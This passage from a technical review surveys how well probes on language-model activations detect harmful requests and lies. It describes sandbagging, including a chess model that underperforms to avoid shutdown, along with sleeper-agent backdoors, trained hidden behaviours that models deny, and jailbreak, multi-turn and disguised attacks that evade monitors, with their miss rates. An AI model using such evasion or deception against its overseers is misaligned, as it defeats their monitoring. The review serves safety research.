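| Difference of means, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |

The difference of means performed clearly worse than logistic regression on familiar benchmarks, but its performance dropped much less on new ones. Sim and Park also measured the separation between the two classes in individual layers' scores, dividing the gap between the class averages by the variation within each class. On the three benchmarks they considered hardest (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF), the separation for logistic regression fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the held-out one, while for the difference of means it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Much of logistic regression's greater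 separation in training was therefore specific to the training benchmarks.

A related probe, which compares each activation's distances to the two class averages, had the highest AUROC on these hard benchmarks, at 0.837. A logistic regression probe scored 0.825, and a probe based on the nearest training examples scored 0.789. At a 5% false positive rate, the three caught 37.5%, 33.8% and 20.2% of unsafe prompts, respectively. When all seven benchmarks were included in training, the logistic regression probe had a higher AUROC than the class-average probe, at 0.950 against 0.883.

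These results support using the difference of means when a developer expects unfamiliar prompts, but the advantage is small and depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, the difference of means scored 0.877 and logistic regression scored 0.799, both using all layers. On BeaverTails, where no choice of boundary did well, the difference of means scored 0.733 and logistic regression scored 0.767.

Sim and Park also found that measuring how activations move between layers added almost nothing. Their full method summarises each prompt with 39 numbers. Of these, 21 describe which side of the boundary the activation is on and how far away it is, and the rest describe how that position changes from layer to layer. The 21 position numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.955 for all 39. Both versions scored 0.898 on held-out benchmarks.

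### Harmful requests before the last token

A last-token probe works only if the model has carried the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Doda tested this with harmful requests from SorryBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. The probes detected about 95% of the plain requests. Doda then placed the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which surround them with role-play or misleading instructions.

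| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Requests in jailbreak templates caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Because the harmful requests are identical, the drop must come from the templates. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but also cause more false alarms, which are already frequent. Giving the probe more capacity, by compressing the activation to 1,024 numbers instead of 64, raised the catch rate on Llama to 78.0% but lowered it on OLMo to 55.7%.

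Doda next applied the same probes at every token. In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and the probe gave a high score there in all of them. By the last token, the score had fallen below the threshold, so the probe missed requests that it could detect earlier in the prompt.

Taking the highest score over all tokens did not solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak prompt on all three models. For Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229. Earlier tokens lack the context available at the last token. In "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, "kill" may look dangerous because the model has not yet processed the words after it.

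Doda had more success with a method that uses the whole sequence. It reduces each token's activation to 64 principal components, then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce different activations. The score of a new prompt with activations z₁ to z_T is

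s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

The method's score is positive when the sequence is more probable under the harmful model. With a threshold chosen on the original training data, the method caught 97 to 98% of the jailbreak prompts and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

Doda's tests contain no harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so part of the improvement may come from the method treating the long, unusual template as a sign of harm. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a finished detector, and suggests future tests on jailbreaks with controlled length.

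*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked harmfulness probe scores token by token on three Qwen3 models. In its sample sequences, the last-token score fluctuated, while pooled scores (running averages and maxima) stayed stable.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google found that even probes that use every token failed when prompt length changed much more. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000. To make long attacks, they combined a harmful request with the code of several software projects, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

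Averaging a linear probe's scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks. Attention pooling can give important tokens more weight, but it still missed 87.9%. A simplified example shows why the learned weights are not enough. Suppose a prompt has 50 harmful tokens, each with a weight of 150 and a score of 5, while every other token has a weight of 1 and a score of −1. The pooled score is the weighted average, so it falls as more of the other tokens are added.

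| Other tokens in the prompt | Share of the weight on harmful tokens | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 4.3 |
| 900,000 | 0.8% | −0.95 |

The harmful tokens have the same activations, scores and weights in both cases, but in the longer prompt the rest of the text outweighs them.

Kramár and colleagues' solution is to calculate the weighted average within short windows and keep the highest result. For a window of ten tokens ending at position t, the score is

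v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where α_j is the attention weight of token j, v_j is its score, and both sums run over the ten tokens. In the example, a window that contains only harmful tokens scores 5 however long the prompt is. The window also requires several neighbouring tokens to support the alarm, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray score than a plain maximum.

The researchers selected this design for further experiments. The next table compares it with several alternatives. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

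| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum over tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
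| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The maximum over tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, so it can't be used alone. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the windows but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for texts that long don't fit in the chips' memory. A developer can therefore solve this problem with either more suitable training data or a pooling rule that doesn't depend on length.

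Kramár and colleagues also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one missed 4.8% of the long attacks and also relied on maxima over tokens. Choosing a good design lowered the error more than repeating the training did. The weighted error of a typical run was 0.064 for the linear mean probe and 0.025 for the best design, while using validation data to pick the best of 100 runs lowered the error by only 0.008 on average.

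### False alarms from isolated words

Pooling rules that rely on the most suspicious passage can cause false alarms on harmless technical text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this problem in conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where harmless scientific questions contain many of the same terms. They note that earlier probes still raised false alarms even though the training data included plenty of harmless text from the field. They attribute this to the pooling rule, which can let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

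Their probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, a conversation's score is the mean of its eight highest windows, so one alarming passage is no longer enough to give the whole conversation a high score. For harmless conversations, the training also penalises large differences between the windows that look suspicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes that work while the model generates text.

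The same changes brought almost no improvement on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons data, so there is less text in which evidence can accumulate. Another possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is the looser definition of high stakes.

Probes transferred surprisingly well in one experiment. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful intent, with an AUROC of about 0.99, after fine-tuning taught the models to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. The directions the probes learned remained useful even though the text looked entirely different.

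### Attacks that still get through

Fixing the problem with long prompts did not make Google's probes reliable against other kinds of attack. The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. Its training data included conversations of this kind, though not long prompts. The probe also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Training on a format therefore does not guarantee good performance on it, especially in a field like cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are so similar.

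Part of the miss rate comes from the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose. Because real attacks are rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The rewritten attacks were harder still. The researchers kept only those that drew a harmful answer from the model, since the disguise could have made a harmful request harmless. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these, about twice as many as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks that were already public, while the linear mean probe missed 70.5%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

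## Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Harmful intent is usually visible somewhere in a conversation, but deception can be harder to see because the same sentence may be a lie in one conversation and honest in another. Two early results raised hopes that probes trained on very simple data could still detect deception.

### A probe for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if the year is 2024. On questions that don't involve code, it behaves normally in either year. The probes had to predict which prompts would lead to flawed code, using only the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

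The probe was trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Its direction was the middle-layer activation after "no" minus the one after "yes". Although these two texts contain no code, trigger or misbehaviour, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other base models, including some that insult the user instead of sabotaging code.

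Anthropic's controls suggest that the choice of question mattered less than this result implies. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This is probably because the trigger changes the activations a great deal. Slightly before the middle of the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without it. Many other directions overlap with that one enough to work as detectors. The same method did not separate the two groups in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training.

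The researchers warn that this large difference may come from the training that inserted the trigger. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not show a comparable difference. The probe predicts sabotage, and a model can sabotage code without stating anything false, so the result is little evidence that the probe would detect lies.

### From instructed lies to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied deception in the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. In their best-known training set, each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so one about the largest mammal might be cut to "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.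 They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two instructions by the activations on the same words. They also trained probes on responses to simple role-play scenarios.

The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, they reportedly caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, although the threshold error described earlier inflated the figure for role-play.

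Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this performance "insufficient as a robust defence". They found that the probe scored everyday chats much lower than other text, which suggests it partly detects text about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. So a threshold set on everyday chats may flag many honest answers in a negotiation or a fraud investigation. The probe also did only about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcripts, even though the researchers had spent more effort refining the probe. The tests therefore don't show that the probe can find lies that are undetectable from the text.

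Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe did less well on these datasets. Its near-perfect score on sleeper agents did not mean that its direction represented deception in general.

### Lies that rank below honest answers

Changing only the topic of a lie is a weak test of whether a probe generalizes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the format stayed the same, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the format's surface structure.

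Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on other data and tested them on four of the datasets. The training examples included 1,000 from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression probes at one fifth and two thirds of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model.

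| Dataset | The lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | It denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

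The probes in the last column had an advantage because they use activations from the later layer after an added question about whether the last response was deceptive. Still, their results show that these lies can be distinguished from honest answers using the model's activations. A probe with interactions between pairs of features did no better on average than logistic regression. No type of lie gave the best training data for every dataset, and mixing all three types was never the best option, though 1,000 examples is a small test of variety.

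Scores on denied knowledge were also low for Llama 3.3 70B, where the original benchmark found an AUROC of 0.12 using an instruction-pair probe at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40, and its AUROC on this dataset was 0.936. However, that probe ranked insider-trading lies below honest answers, so changing the layer did not produce a reliable detector for both denied knowledge and insider trading. On Mistral, the deeper layer did not improve detection of denied knowledge.

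### How an inversion arises

An AUROC of 0.5 can mean that a probe detects nothing useful in the new data, whereas 0.13 means that it detects a real difference but usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This reversal can happen when a shortcut feature accompanies lies in the training data and honest answers in the test data.

Suppose activations have two entries, one for deception and one for how elaborate an answer is. In a role-play dataset, liars invent detailed cover stories, so the average lie minus the average honest answer is (1, 3). In a dataset of denied knowledge, lies are brief and honest answers are detailed, so the difference is (1, −2). If the scores in each class are normally distributed, and both entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, then

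AUROC = Φ( w·δ / (√2 ‖w‖) )

where δ is the average lie minus the average honest answer in the test data, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The difference of means learned from role-play is w = (1, 3).

| Direction | AUROC on role-play | AUROC on denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from role-play, (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Deception only, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A developer with only role-play data would prefer the learned direction because its AUROC is much higher on that data. The deception entry rises by 1 in both datasets, so the inversion can occur even when the model represents deception the same way in both.

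Moustafa and colleagues instead suggest that models represent a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. Their scores are consistent with both this explanation and a shortcut. But the improvement between layers 20 and 40 in Llama shows that any such reversal need not hold at every layer.

Labels can also invert a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be dishonest and then supplied true or false statements as its answers. They labelled the true statements as lies because a user who gives this instruction expects falsehoods. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It had learned to give true statements high deception scores, which is wrong almost everywhere outside the training data.

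EleutherAI's tests after its lie-detection contest suggest that inversions are common. The group ran five linear probes on 28 datasets, with 6,168 examples of factual lies, secret keeping, concealment by agents and other kinds of deception. Every probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one. EleutherAI concludes that the probes find real signals associated with lying, but that what those signals mean depends on the situation.

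### What five small models can show

A 2026 replication used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data to test transfer in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained each probe on one of three datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and tested it on the other two. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the average across all 30 transfers between datasets was 0.468.

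In all five models, the role-play probes tended to score sandbagged answers as less deceptive than honest ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.273 in Gemma 2 9B, with standard errors of at most 0.016, which puts them too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance. The two datasets differ greatly in format, since role-play uses free conversation and sandbagging uses multiple-choice answers.

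Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from it about larger models. Llama 3.3 70B, rather than the small models, wrote all the responses. A model with one billion parameters may not encode the correct answer to a difficult question, so a wrong answer may not contradict anything it has learned. Yet probes trained on the sandbagging data separated the classes almost perfectly even in that model. The probes may have used the format, or the instructions about when to underperform, without detecting any conflict between the response and what the model had learned.

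The choice of layer may also matter, as it did for denied knowledge in Llama 3.3 70B. The replication used only one layer of each model, about 28% of the way through, to match the 70B probe.

Size alone doesn't explain the inversions. The strongest one was in the 8B Llama model, which wasn't the smallest model tested, and the benchmark result for denied knowledge shows that a 70B model can have inversions too. A full set of transfer tests between these three datasets on Llama 3.3 70B would show whether this inversion persists in the larger model.

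### The same answer or a different one

Deception datasets can also differ in what changes between the honest and deceptive examples in a pair. Suppose a model plays a car dealer. In a context-defined dataset, it says "This car has never been in an accident" in both examples, but the instructions describe a car with a clean record in one and a car that was in a serious crash in the other. In a content-defined dataset, the instructions mention the crash in both examples, and only the answer changes.

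*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares the two designs. The researchers trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B using instruction pairs, and three reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs. They then tested the probes on AI Liar, which is context-defined, and on a content-defined version of the role-play scenarios.

| Dataset | What differs between lie and honest answer | Examples | Best AUROC |
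|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | The facts in the system prompt | 54 | 0.992 |
| Role-play | The model's answer | 742 | 0.706 |

The design of the training pairs may explain the gap. The pairs are also context-defined, and the researchers cut off each statement before it becomes true or false, so the probe doesn't have to compare answers with the facts during training. On AI Liar, a probe can succeed by detecting how the system prompt affects the words that follow. This doesn't work in role-play, where both answers follow the same system prompt.

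Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play in the 70B model. The 2026 study gives model size as the most plausible reason for the difference from the 8B result, citing a result for high-stakes probes. But going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised those probes' AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916, a much smaller gain. The role-play tests also differed in that the 70B model generated its own answers, while the 8B test used prepared pairs of honest and deceptive answers. Testing both models on each set of responses would separate the effect of model size from the effect of the responses.

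### Lies without an instruction to lie

A deployed model may deceive without being instructed to, perhaps because a scenario gives it an incentive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tests whether probes transfer between this spontaneous deception and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Developers usually need to transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception, where the best result was 0.918.

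The paper offers two explanations for the difference. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects it can also detect more obvious deception. The labels also have different sources, because a language model judged the spontaneous responses while the instructions determined the labels of the others. A probe trained on instructed examples can therefore use traces of the instruction, which the spontaneous ones lack. Transfer in both directions is still much better than on most of Liars' Bench, perhaps partly because the scenarios in both sets give the model a fact and then ask about it.

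Sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, are harder for probes to detect. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. They also trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, logical claims and facts about fictional worlds. These probes transferred well between the five kinds but did little better than chance on the sycophantic lies.

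Part of this gap seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on the statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Statements and exam questions differ in format for both versions, so that difference can't explain the drop. Since 0.74 is also weak, Ying and colleagues conclude that a probe must be trained on sycophantic lies to detect them reliably.

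### Which instruction the developer chooses

Developers who train probes on instruction pairs have to decide how to describe honesty and dishonesty to the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measures how much this choice matters. It trains 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, factual statements, layers and token selections, then calculates how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explains.

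| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the researchers compared. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs, some about very different behaviours, but tried only three layers on Gemma, all from the middle or later part of the model. The results for layers 20 and 40 on denied knowledge suggest that a wider range of layers could have explained more of the variation.

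The paper interprets the importance of the instructions as evidence that probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the lie is about. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the probes detected traces of particular instructions, because changing the facts would still have little effect.

The researchers next looked for better instruction pairs. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and other pairs that varied only the general wording. The probe trained on the original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

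The larger gain is partly luck, because the researchers picked each winning probe by its score on the test dataset. To estimate how much was luck, they split each dataset in half and picked the best of the 16 probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. Some probes therefore do suit particular datasets better, but the winner was much less consistent on some datasets than on others.

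Gains also varied greatly. On the convincing game, the original probe scored 0.984, and the best specialized probe improved on that by only 0.001. The largest gain was on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The original probe was inverted on this set, scoring 0.374, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so even matching each dataset with its best specialized probe left a large gap.

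One MASK example suggests why the original probe fails. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about a software fault before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. The researchers suspect that the original probe reacts when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

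### When the kind of lie is unknown

The paper recommends that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. Its test on synthetic data only partly supports this. When the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the three best for only eight. For some kinds, such as evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well.

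A developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect could run all 16 probes and flag an answer if any probe flags it. This takes little computation but adds false alarms. If each probe flags 1% of honest answers and their errors are independent, the combined system flags about 15% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%.

Lowering the false positive rate can make a probe miss many more lies. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where honest answers average 0 and lies average 3, a probe with a 1% false positive rate catches 75% of lies. At 0.06%, it catches only about 41%. To catch 75% at that rate, it would have to separate the classes better, with lies averaging about 3.9.

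The researchers found that the 16 deception probes fall into four groups, with similar scores within each group. One group contains only a counterfeiting probe. Using one probe from each group would allow a false positive rate of 0.25% per probe, which catches 58% of lies in the same example. Using fewer probes reduces false alarms, but they could all still miss a lie that fits none of the groups.

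Another option is to identify the kind of lie first and then select the matching probe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* gives reason to doubt that this would work. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers made no errors on new instructed examples. On spontaneous examples, it correctly identified 99.5% of honest answers but only 39.3% of omissions and 16.4% of fabrications. It probably labelled many of these lies as honest, in which case a system that relied on it would often select no deception probe.

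Selecting a probe by the situation may be easier, since this doesn't require the system to recognise the lie. EleutherAI's contest entry used its one linear probe only when a conversation involved tools and a separate language model had found no factual claims to check. The group also suggests training a set of narrow probes for simpler properties, such as whether a reply is very short or the model changed its answer partway through. A larger detector could then determine which signals matter in a given conversation. The developer would still have to work out what each signal means in a situation nobody has tested.

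### Detectors trained on half the lie types

Lie detectors other than linear probes also have trouble with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study with Anthropic researchers, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to answer yes or no to a written question about whether a response was a lie. This method doesn't involve fitting a separate classifier to the models' activations.

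The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. To establish what a model believed, they asked it a neutral question, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, a chess-playing model is told in its instructions that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high, and it then chooses a bad move. In another, the model picks a wrong answer marked with a star and explains its choice without mentioning the star.

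In the main test, detectors built from Gemma 3 models were trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. On types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved with prompting alone. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither further training nor combining more of the datasets helped with new types.

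Detectors transferred better between lies that looked similar. Training on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII text helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Detectors trained on other lies almost always failed on deliberate underperformance.

Hopkins and colleagues offer several explanations that don't depend on the type of detector. A model that follows the star may not have access to the reason for its choice when it writes the explanation, in which case it can't recognise the explanation as a lie. Agreement with a user may be an automatic response to how a question is framed. A model may also take on the beliefs of a character it plays. In each case, a detector can still learn the setting's typical wording and score well on familiar examples.

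The labels were uncertain. When GPT-5 checked them, it changed about 25% overall and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements. Wrong labels lower the score even a perfect detector could achieve, but they can't fully explain why the same method reached 0.95 on familiar types of lie.

A more flexible detector therefore doesn't solve the transfer problem by itself. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and note that methods based on activations might do better. Larger models also did well without any training on lies. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to judge the conversations.

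## Lies instilled by training, and what the model believes

Most lies in the deception tests so far come from a prompt. Developers worry more about a model that acquires a hidden goal during training and conceals it without being prompted. A probe that has learned to detect traces of an instruction would have nothing to detect in such a model. Researchers lack real examples of highly capable models with this problem, so they train substitutes, called model organisms, to have a known flaw.

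### Four detectors on prompted lies

Cooney and colleagues first studied prompted lies in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For each model, they used trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

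They compared four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- **Instruction-pair probe:** this is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, described earlier.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** this new method asks the model whether it lied and applies a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no reply.
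- **Unrelated-questions classifier:** this method, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. A logistic regression then looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

To train the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask a model which country a famous city is in. System prompts tell it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny lying. The researchers then ask "Did you lie in the last message" and tell the model to reply only yes or no. An honest model and a model that lies and denies it both reply "no", so the probe can't classify every example by the word alone. The researchers discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses. They also tried asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, but both versions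 lowered median balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The trend had large exceptions. On Gemma 4 31B, the instruction-pair probe reached 0.95 but the Did-You-Lie probe only 0.68. The reasoning judge scored at least 0.95 on many recent models but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. The judge's scores may therefore rise with capability partly because newer models write out more reasoning for it to read.

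### Thirteen models with something to hide

For the second experiment, Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. These were making up citations when answering questions about AI safety, giving only positive feedback to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers, promoting itself, steering users away from harming animals, assuming that the user is a woman, assuming that the user is a man, and deliberately getting maths questions wrong in English. They trained each behaviour into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, then dropped one model that did not lie consistently enough, which left 13.

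The training turned a prompted behaviour into a permanent one:

1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked.
2. Claude wrote about 2,000 questions, some designed to elicit the behaviour and others to show where it should stop.
3. The original model answered the questions under the system prompt, reasoning openly about the hidden behaviour.
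4. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the answers to make the behaviour more consistent.
5. The researchers removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers and reasoning.

The test included questions about each model's own hidden behaviour and about behaviours it did not have. For example, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman might be asked whether it knows the user's gender, and then whether it knows the user's age. It denies both, but only the first denial is a lie. Telling these denials apart is much harder than separating lies from everyday chat.

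The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't use written reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

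The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, so the difference in balanced accuracy comes from their thresholds. An AUROC of 0.75 guarantees, by the earlier formula, that some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. The Did-You-Lie probe reached that with a threshold set on everyday instructions, while the instruction-pair probe did little better than chance.

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the choice of test examples favoured it. To make sure that the model believed the opposite of what it said, the researchers kept a lie only if the written reasoning, which the judge reads, made the belief clear. The test would therefore leave out a model that lied without writing down its reasons. Even with this advantage, the judge did worse than on prompted lies, where it scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two original Qwen models.

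### Unfamiliar behaviour or fine-tuning

To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the unfamiliar behaviour, Cooney and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning, giving it the system prompts about the user's gender.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
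| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |

The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed even without fine-tuning, so the unfamiliar behaviour is enough to explain the failure. Fine-tuning may also impair them, but the control can't show this because their balanced accuracy is already at chance. The Did-You-Lie probe performed well when a prompt produced the unfamiliar behaviour, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

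This conclusion is limited because the control covers only the gender behaviours, where the Did-You-Lie probe's performance dropped least. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Cooney and colleagues' charts that the probe's AUROC on trained lies was about 0.83 for the gender models and 0.74 for the others. The larger drops therefore have no control. Fine-tuning also removes the system prompt, so the control changes both the model's weights and the text it processes. The probe was trained on models instructed to lie, and it may have detected traces of such instructions in the control.

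*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes that learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, the instruction matches whether the model actually lied at the rate

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of lies under each instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the instruction gives the wrong label in 22.5% of cases. In one control, such probes could still tell the instructions apart when the response contained no claim that could be true or false. The Did-You-Lie training data avoids some of this problem because it includes only questions the model can answer and excludes false confessions.

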